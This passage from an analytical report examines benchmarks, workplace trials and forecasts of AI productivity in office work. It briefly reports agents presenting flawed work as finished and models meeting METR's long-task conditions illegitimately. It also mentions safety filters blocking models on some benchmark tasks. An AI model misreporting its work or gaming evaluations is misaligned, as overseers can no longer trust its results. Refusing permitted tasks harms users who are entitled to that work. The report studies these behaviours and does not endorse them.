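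The formula also includes no time for reviewing the expert's own work. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiles intensive inspections of 85 spreadsheets used by organisations, which found errors in 94% of them. If the expert's work gets the same 109-minute review as the model's, including when the expert redoes a failed task, GPT-5's speed-up rises from 1.12 to 1.20 and the ceiling rises from 3.6 to 4.5.

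The 109 minutes is a rough estimate of the time a manager would spend. Patwardhan and colleagues took it from the first time each grader marked a task. A manager who wrote the brief and has only one file to read might be quicker. But a manager who signs off a valuation has to check every number, while a grader can decide which file is better without doing so.

The published speed-up is probably a little too high, because the calculation multiplies the average failure rate by the average task length, although models fail more often on long tasks. If half the tasks took two hours and half took ten, and a model failed only the ten-hour ones, the formula would give three hours of rework per task, but the true average would be five. However, the experts' times are self-reported, and elsewhere in the paper the average for the same 220 tasks is 9.5 hours, rather than the 6.7 used in the calculation.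 With the longer time, GPT-5's speed-up would rise to about 1.24.

Rare, serious errors could matter more than any of this, and Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that they left them out. GPT-5 saves about $54 per task. If one file in a hundred contained a serious error that the reviewer missed and a human expert wouldn't have made, an average loss of $5,400 per error would cancel the saving. A loss of that size would be large for an error in a concierge's procedure but very small for one in a company valuation.

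### Why omissions take longest to find

Omissions are harder to catch than wrong numbers, which a reviewer can find by comparing every number in the file with its source, because an omission leaves nothing in the file to check. A reviewer can verify the six tenancies that a model listed from the property workbook described earlier by looking up six leases, but finding the three it missed means going through all the other leases. By then the reviewer has done most of the original task. In the formula, *R* approaches *H*, and if the two are equal, even a perfect model saves no time.

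People are also bad at noticing what is missing. In nine experiments that Panko cites, more than 1,000 participants inspecting spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average. According to *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008), they found nearly 90% of typing and pointing errors in short formulas but far fewer omissions. Experience doesn't seem to help much. In one study Panko describes, experienced spreadsheet users finished sooner but found no more errors.

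Older checking software had the same weakness. *Spreadsheet Auditing Software* (2010) tested several tools and found that they did reasonably well on every type of error except omissions. An AI model can read both the brief and the workbook, so it should be able to catch more omissions. But the agent that built the file is an unreliable source on what is missing from it, because agents usually report flawed work as done.

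A reviewer can also check and correct the work as it happens. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues, 2026) presents PISTA, an Excel agent that stops whenever it changes data or formulas, or makes a decision that affects later steps. It explains what it did and shows the formula, and the user can correct that step before PISTA continues. If the correction affects later steps, PISTA redoes them and keeps the old version for comparison.

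Sixteen people used both PISTA and an ordinary agent. With PISTA they caught errors that, according to the researchers, they would have missed in a finished file. This is plausible because a wrong choice of rows is easier to see when the agent makes it than after ten more formulas depend on it. But the sample is small, and someone has to sit with the agent while it works. That person may spend the time saved on *R* watching the agent during *M*, a period that costs the employer nothing when the agent works alone.

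### Workplace trials

Trials with office workers avoid some of these assumptions, because the time people take with AI already includes any checking and correcting they choose to do. The best trials randomly assign people to work with or without AI and have graders mark the work without knowing who used it.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) did both with 143 staff at the Central Bank of Ireland. Some answered questions about insurance companies' reports, and others about a large insurance dataset. In each group, randomly selected participants used a tool built on GPT-4o.

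On the reports, people with AI took 33 minutes on average instead of 50, a saving of 34%, and their answers scored 17% higher. On the dataset, they did not save a significant amount of time and scored 12% lower. The participants reported their own times, so the quality results are more reliable than the time results. The dataset comparison may also have slightly favored the people without AI, because they received a workbook that already contained pivot tables.

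By GDPval's formula, GPT-4o should have slowed people down on both tasks. It probably helped with the reports because the staff used it to find answers in a long document, and looking up one answer takes much less time than reviewing a finished file. The staff who used AI did well when the answer was in one section, but did worse than those without it when they had to collect information from the whole document.

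*The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (UK Department for Business and Trade, 2025) tested Microsoft's Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Excel and PowerPoint. Observers timed staff doing short tasks with and without Copilot, and an analyst marked the results blind, from 1 (poor) to 5 (perfect).

| Task | Minutes with Copilot | Minutes without | Accuracy with | Accuracy without |
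|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis in Excel | 25.0 | 20.6 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| PowerPoint slides | 10.8 | 18.5 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Summarising reports | 12.6 | 41.6 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Writing emails | 7.5 | 7.7 | 4.3 | 4 |

Only six Copilot users and five other staff took part, so any one of these numbers could be luck. But the pattern resembles the Irish one, with gains on documents and losses on data. The time saved on slides is misleading, because Copilot users finished almost eight minutes sooner but produced a much less accurate deck that somebody would have had to correct.

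The department also asked staff to keep a diary for a week, and 300 of them took part. They recorded how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. At first, Copilot seemed to save 0.8 hours per presentation. The saving fell to 0.3 hours when the evaluators counted time spent on unused outputs as a loss, and to zero when they also counted time spent on tasks that staff had taken on only because they had Copilot. For data analysis, the saving fell from 2 hours to 0.6, and even the lower figure conflicts with the timed sessions, in which Copilot users were slower.

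Staff said that with Copilot, checking took longer for 30% of their slide tasks but less time for about half of their emails.

Much larger trials have measured time but not quality. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (2025), Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues gave Copilot to a random half of 7,137 workers at 66 large firms and followed them for six months through Microsoft's usage logs. People who used it in more than half of the weeks spent 3.6 fewer hours a week on email, a 31% reduction. The average reduction among everyone who received a licence, including those who rarely used it, was 1.3 hours. There was weaker evidence that regular users finished documents 5% to 25% faster, and no change in the time they spent in meetings. A companion paper, *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), puts the time saved on documents at 12%.

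Logs are better evidence than memory, but these researchers couldn't see the content of the work, so they don't know whether the documents completed faster were any good. Most of them work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot. The experiment also provides little evidence about spreadsheets and slides, because few participants were using Copilot in Excel or PowerPoint at the time.

Other studies rely on what workers say they save:

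| Study | Who answered | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| UK Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 Copilot users and 2,535 non-users | 19 minutes a day |
| UK cross-government trial | Copilot users among 20,000 civil servants | 26 minutes a day |
| Danish study | 25,000 workers in 11 occupations | 3% of working time |
| OpenAI | Business users of ChatGPT | 40 to 60 minutes a day |

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) adjusted for differences between users and non-users, such as their jobs and their enthusiasm for AI. But most users had volunteered or been nominated by colleagues, so some of the difference may remain. The UK Government's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* had no comparison group, which may be one reason its figure is higher. The Danish researchers matched survey answers to official records of hours and pay (Fortune,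 2025) and found no measurable effect on either, as Dillon and colleagues note. OpenAI's *The state of enterprise AI* (2025) gives the highest figure, and OpenAI has the most to gain from a high one.

Savings also vary with the task and the person. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) reports an average saving of 1.9% across 156 work tasks, but 11.8% for problem-solving and data analysis. Workers with 20 years less experience saved about two percentage points more. In the Irish trial, the people with the lowest scores beforehand also gained the most on the reports. Experienced professionals, who are the standard of comparison in most of the tests described so far, may therefore save less time than juniors, though they are probably better at spotting bad assumptions.

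Vendors' case studies report much larger savings. OpenAI's customer story about Model ML, a startup whose agents make decks for finance firms, describes an asset manager where a tearsheet (a short company profile) once took an analyst about an hour and now takes about five minutes. That is about 12 times as fast, but OpenAI doesn't say there whether the five minutes include checking. If an analyst then spent 25 minutes checking the page, the process would be only twice as fast as before. In Model ML's own test of workbooks, GPT-5.6 Sol took seven minutes per workbook and got every key output right in only half of them, so people still need to check its work.

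Most of these trials used the assistants of 2023 to 2025, which were much weaker than the agents of late 2026. Better models should raise *w*, and they may also produce drafts that are easier to repair. Poeltl and colleagues found that agents building financial models in 2026 took far less time than the estimates for humans, but they warn that the time saved has to be weighed against the wrong answers. A trial with the newest agents would need to time the review and repair as well as the first draft. A Harvard Business School team registered a study, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work*, to compare the quality and productivity of work done with custom-built agents and with a standard Copilot. It was due to start in February 2026.

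### Business use

Businesses are using the strongest models much more, regardless of the trial results. OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* (2026), published on 2 December, covers customers on its two business plans. Between 20 April and 22 November, weekly requests per active user rose 3.5-fold for OpenAI's frontier reasoning models and 1.4-fold for all models, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Business Requests to Frontier Reasoning Models Tripled in Seven Months* (2026). Frontier models' share of requests therefore grew about 2.5-fold.

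This is evidence of uptake, but it doesn't measure quality. People may send more requests because the answers are useful, or because they have to ask four times to get a usable chart.

OpenAI's researchers looked for a link between quality and usage across 19 types of department. Those in which GPT-5.6 had improved more on GDPval tended to shift more of their use to frontier models, with a correlation of 0.34, which would explain about 12% of the variation between departments. With only 19 types of department, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would arise by chance about 15% of the time. The researchers say that benchmarks leave out much of what drives usage.

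People are also handing over longer jobs. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, studied Codex, which OpenAI first built for programmers. The number of active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people who weren't software developers. The share of individual users who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that by June, Codex produced 64% of the text, measured in tokens, that enterprise customers got from Codex and ChatGPT combined.

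Johnston and colleagues, most of whom work for OpenAI, also report that the median employee in a legal role at the company generated 13 times as much model output in June 2026 as in November 2025. Much of that is probably intermediate work that nobody needs to read. But if even a modest part of it ends up in contracts or advice, lawyers either spend more of their day reviewing or check each page less carefully.

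## Turning scores into dates and lead times

We need two scores on the same test, one below the human standard and one above it, to say when models reached human level. The date then falls between the releases of the two models that got those scores. GDPval is the only test of finished deliverables with such a pair. For the others, any date for human level is a forecast or a guess about how people would have scored.

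### The procedure

1. Keep to one version of the test. When METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, replaced its set of tasks, it accepted that this slightly changed the quantity it was estimating.
2. Choose the threshold before looking at the dates, and say how it treats ties.
3. Decide which harness and budget to accept, and flag any score that comes from a different setup.
4. List the models by release date. OpenAI published GDPval in September 2025, but GPT-4o's score on it belongs to May 2024.
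5. Take the last model below the threshold and the first one above it, and interpolate between them in log-odds.
6. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices and report the range.

The log-odds of a score *p* are

*L* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)),

which is zero at 50%, negative below it and positive above it. This scale suits scores because a percentage can't keep rising at a steady rate past 100, and because small changes near the ends mean more than they seem to. Going from 2% to 4% is a step of 0.71, close to the 0.81 for going from 10% to 20%. Going from 10% to 12% is a step of only 0.20. The writer Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that failing to appreciate this was one reason his early forecasts were too slow.

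If the two models have release dates *d*₁ and *d*₂ and log-odds *L*₁ and *L*₂, the estimated date for a threshold *L*\* is

*d*₁ + (*d*₂ − *d*₁) × (*L*\* − *L*₁)/(*L*₂ − *L*₁).

### When models reached parity on GDPval

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-5.2 on 11 December, 126 days later. Their win-or-tie rates were 39% and 70.9%, or −0.447 and 0.890 in log-odds. If the log-odds rose linearly between the two releases, the rate would have reached 50% a third of the way through, on 18 September. It would have reached 60%, a threshold that allows for ties in a fifth of comparisons, on 26 October.

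Neither threshold quite suits both models, because GPT-5 had few ties and GPT-5.2 had many. If each tie counts as half a win, parity is 50% however many ties there are. On that measure GPT-5 scored about 37.2% and GPT-5.2 about 60.4%, which puts the crossing on 16 October, probably the best single estimate.

Sampling error moves the date by little more than a week. The difference in harness could matter more, because GPT-5.2 had tools that GPT-5 lacked. If those tools would have added five points to GPT-5's score, the October date moves back to the end of September. Fitting a straight line to the percentages instead of the log-odds moves the first two dates by only one day and three days, because the two scores are on either side of the threshold and only four months apart.

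The crossing date also depends on the choice of model series. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 47.6% in August, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored roughly 60% in November. Anthropic's models would therefore have crossed 50% before the end of August and 60% in late November. Across all the choices, the crossing dates span about three months, and the choice of threshold accounts for most of that range.

An interpolated date describes the trend between model releases. No OpenAI model available in mid-September, for example, scored exactly 50%. Release dates are better for finding when a model at parity went on sale. Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was at parity if a fifth of its comparisons were ties. GPT-5.2, released in December, was clearly past parity.

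The earliest score in the series is GPT-4o's 12.5% in May 2024, about 17 months before mid-October 2025. The interval from novice to parity is at least that long, because an older model might also have scored 12.5%, and GPT-4o was probably above novice level in some occupations.

The end date of the next interval, from parity to clear superiority, is unknown. GPT-5.5 was probably not yet winning outright three times in four by April 2026, so the interval had probably lasted at least six months by then. Later models may well have passed that threshold, but nobody can say when without human-graded scores for them.

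### Lead times on the other tests

The table lists the first and latest reported scores. The dates are release dates for GDPval, GDP.xlsx and OpenAI's banking test, and publication dates for the rest. "Not measured" means no human score exists on the same scale.

| Test and measure | First score | Latest score | Months between | Human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval, wins or ties | 12.5%, May 2024 | 84.9%, April 2026 | 23 | Crossed, autumn 2025 |
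| OpenAI's banking spreadsheets, mean score | 68.4%, December 2025 | 87.3%, March 2026 | 3 | Not measured |
| GDP.xlsx, strict pass rate | About 10%, early 2026 | 38.3%, September 2026 | About 7 | Not measured |
| PresentBench, mean score | 62.5, March 2026 | 82.8, October 2026 | 7 | Not measured |
| APEX-Agents, strict pass rate | 24.0%, January 2026 | 75.5%, September 2026 (revised test) | 8 | Not measured |
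| AutomationBench, correct final state | 18.1%, July 2026 | 51.4%, November 2026 | 4 | Not measured |
| Remote Labor Index, automation rate | 2.5%, October 2025 | 41.3%, November 2026 | 13 | Not crossed |
| Epoch AI's own tasks, mean score | 65%, October 2026 | 82%, November 2026 | 1 | Not crossed on any task |

Five of the eight tests have no human score, so we can't say when models reach human level on them. On APEX-Agents, we would learn more about human level by testing twenty consultants than by testing the next five models.

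In the Epoch row, human level is the standard that Hong applied to the work, not a score that a person achieved.

GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons on GDPval, but graders accepted its work on only 6.3% of Remote Labor Index projects. AI has therefore reached parity on specified tasks while still falling far short on freelance projects. Counting from October 2025, this lag had lasted 13 months by November 2026 and hadn't ended. It doesn't apply directly to spreadsheets and reports, because most of the Index is design and media work.

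Progress also looks faster on the newer tests. The odds of a win or tie on GDPval rose by about 17% a month, while the odds of acceptance on the Index rose by about 30% a month. Progress may have sped up, but better harnesses and larger budgets also raised the later Index scores, so the two rates aren't directly comparable.

### How extrapolation misleads

Interpolation estimates a date from known scores on either side of it, whereas extrapolation has no later score to constrain the estimate. GDPval allows a fair test of extrapolation because the benchmark came out shortly before models reached parity.

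Patwardhan and colleagues wrote that the scores of OpenAI's models rose roughly linearly over time. A straight line drawn in September 2025 through the scores of GPT-4o and GPT-5 reaches 50% in mid-February 2026. Fitting the line in log-odds instead moves the date to late December 2025. A line through o3 and GPT-5, the two most recent models at the time, reaches 50% only in July 2026 because their scores were similar. GPT-5.2 came out earlier in December 2025 and scored 70.9%, so all three forecasts were too late.

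On the Remote Labor Index, the same calculation gives a date of mid-December 2026 for reaching 50%. Fable 5 scored 15.8% in July 2026 and Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% in November, a rise of 1.32 in log-odds over four months. At that pace, the remaining 0.35 would take just over a month.

That date shouldn't be taken seriously. The best September model in Anthropic's table, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%. In September, extrapolating from that score and July's would have put 50% in spring 2027. One more model brought the forecast forward by about five months. Anthropic's table also doesn't describe the agents' budgets and harnesses, which may have changed between July and November. Human level on the Index is at least 50% and could be higher. If a second freelancer would match the first on 70% of projects, the same line reaches human level in late February.

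Drawing a smooth line also means assuming that the projects models still fail are like the ones they recently began to complete, which may not be true. A model that learns to make acceptable 3D scenes can succeed at dozens more projects at once, and then stall on those that require transcribing music.

### A new test resets the scale

On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis launched GDPx, a 206-task test covering 11 fields. Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first on the GDPx leaderboard with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%.

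Opus 5.5's results vary widely because the tests differ. It had a mean score of 98% on short office tasks, passed 73.5% of APEX-Agents 1.1 and had 21.3% of its projects accepted on the Index. The 12% figure alone is therefore not enough to conclude that AI is bad at professional work.

Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) are open in *GDPx* about choosing tasks for their difficulty. They discuss how much expertise it takes to write a finance or cybersecurity task that current models solve less than a fifth of the time, and to make sure it is hard for the right reasons. They left out government, real estate and insurance because they expect AI revenue to come from other fields first. GDPx is therefore not a representative sample of office work. Its leaderboard also lists no human score.

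Some scores are also low because safety filters sometimes block Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on the cybersecurity, biology and alignment tasks. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking without those fields.

Nearly every model scored exactly zero on GDPx in finance and law, the two fields closest to this report's subject. These zeros are almost useless for estimating dates, because the log-odds of zero are minus infinity and a trend line can't start there. A zero also doesn't show whether a model narrowly failed every task or couldn't begin any of them. GDPx will become informative about finance when models start to pass some of its finance tasks.

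GDPval can still be the right test for dating what happened in 2025, even though it was too easy by 2026. Kan and colleagues call it "woefully inadequate" for today's models, mainly because its tasks predate capable agents. They have a point, since the last human-graded scores cluster between 80% and 85%. But anyone who follows only the newest and hardest test will always see models score near the bottom.

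### Time horizons

METR avoids some of these problems by measuring a task's difficulty as the time it takes a human expert. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length, in human expert time, at which the model would succeed half the time. This isn't the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

METR first pays skilled people to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve that relates the chance of success to the human time. In log-odds the curve is a straight line,

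ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *β* ln(*h*/*t*),

where *t* is the human time for a task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon and *β* says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

For example, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that METR estimates the time horizons of the best public models of early 2026 at about 12 hours for 50% success and 1.5 hours for 80%. These figures imply a *β* of two thirds. Such a model would succeed on about 31% of tasks that take a person 40 hours. If the curve held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99% only on tasks of about 44 seconds. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more of these short tasks. For an employer who can't tolerate failures, the 80% horizon is still more useful than the 50% one.

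The horizon also doesn't show how success is distributed across tasks. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it succeeded every time on a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

#### The latest figures

The 50% horizon has risen quickly since then. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the update shows that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

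These numbers are less exact than they look. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its earlier task set could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours; the update adds longer tasks. Metavert also reports that METR reviewed the apparent successes on tasks of more than eight hours and rejected at least 16% of them because the model had met the test's conditions illegitimately.

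*Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in the human times, including people who failed the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of about four months, an error that large would shift the date of any given horizon by nearly five months.

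Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether multiplying task length by the same factor always adds the same difficulty. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, he found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to five-hour tasks. Both are tenfold increases, so a steady doubling time does not necessarily mean steady progress.

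#### From software to office work

METR's original tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and results that a program can check. The human times come from people who were new to each project, so a one-week task on this scale is one that would take a newcomer a week.

METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If horizons double every four months everywhere, a field where the horizon is ten times shorter lags by roughly 13 months, and one where it is a hundred times shorter lags by roughly 27 months.

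Real work inside AI companies seems to lag in this way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares an estimate of METR's 80% horizon with data that OpenAI and Google published about their own internal tasks. The extrapolated frontier horizon for September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

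The comparison is rough. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of benchmark scores, and the ratios fell to 33 and 41 when he used the same models on both sides. Critics also told him that some internal tasks may be impossible for anyone, which would lower the horizon. But even a ratio of 33 is large, and it is consistent with METR's finding that agents do worse when tasks are messy and when a person judges the whole result.

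Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two tasks from the November update that depend on judgement. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

A time horizon also only makes sense if longer tasks are harder. GDPval meets this condition, because win rates fell steadily as the professional's time rose. The Remote Labor Index doesn't, because agents did as well or slightly better on longer projects. Its *β* is about zero, so a model that succeeds on 41% of projects whatever their length has no 50% horizon, while one that succeeds on 51% has an infinite one. For mixed office work, the type of task may predict success better than the number of hours, so anyone who claims that models can now do "a week of work" should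 specify the type of work.

### Forecasts and their record

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress, at least on benchmarks. The cases in the table come from Todd, Cotra and Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

| Who forecast | What they expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Todd, in August 2025 | 32% on FrontierMath (very hard maths problems) by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
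| Todd, on a forecasting panel | 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro (programming) by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, according to Todd | An 80% METR horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Cotra, in January 2026 | A 50% METR horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026 | About a working week by November |
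| Epoch AI's survey, median | 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025 | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's survey, median | 60% on OSWorld (short computer tasks) by the end of 2025 | 72.6% |

In Todd's account, superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events) and the general public underestimated AI the most, AI experts came closer, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, whose median date for AI solving a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. It happened in September 2026.

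The FrontierMath rows show that accuracy varied between forecasters. Epoch's respondents were almost exactly right about the end of 2025. Todd's later forecast for a year after that was lower than the score models had already reached by then. Todd says he was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he chose a forecast between the old trend and the new one.

OSWorld is the closest of these tests to office work, and forecasters underestimated the score on it by 12.6 percentage points. They expected a log-odds gain of 1.5 from the starting score of 24.5%, about three quarters of the actual gain of about 2.1.

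They did better on the economy. Todd and most others expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. His revenue forecast of $225 billion by the end of 2026 may even prove too high. This record supports shortening a sceptic's forecast for benchmark scores, but gives much weaker support for shortening a forecast about jobs.

Assessments of the scenario *AI 2027* split the same way. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70% to 90% of its pace, which makes it one of the more accurate forecasts. Naam finds that it overstates the length of tasks AI can do inside OpenAI and Google by a factor of more than 100. Todd looks mostly at benchmarks and revenue, while Naam looks at work that staff handed to agents.

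### Why the dates are decades apart

The most distant date comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, for which the Forecasting Research Institute polled a panel in April and May 2026. The panel forecast when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047, more than 20 years after models reached parity on GDPval in 2025.

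Much of this gap comes from the definitions. GDPval compares a model with one experienced professional at a time and counts a tie in the model's favour, while the Institute's milestone requires the model to beat the best tenth of professionals. GDPval also averages over 44 occupations, so strong results in one can make up for weak results in another. The Institute's milestone requires success in every occupation, so its date depends on the slowest one. If each of 44 occupations had a 95% chance of reaching the required level by some year, and those chances were independent, the chance that all 44 had reached it would be about 10%. Real occupations would tend to reach it together, which raises that figure, but the full milestone would still come well after the average occupation got there.

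An occupation includes work that GDPval leaves out, such as talking to clients and finding out what they need. Anson Ho of Epoch AI chose a much narrower target, his own job, which lets him check progress task by task. By November 2026, no model had met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task in its test. Even if forecasters agree on how good the models are, the date for Ho's job could be many years earlier than the date for every occupation, or a little later than the date for GDPval.

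Definitions probably can't account for 20 years or more by themselves. If METR's four-month doubling continued in every field, even a field with a horizon a thousand times shorter than software's would reach software's current horizon in about 40 months. A forecaster who says 2050 must expect the doubling to slow or some occupations to depend on abilities that don't improve with it. The failures on METR's judgement tasks support the second possibility, but they come from only two tasks. The panel's record on benchmarks suggests that its dates may be too late. Its members answered before the autumn's models and mathematical results, and a new poll would show how much those have changed their minds.
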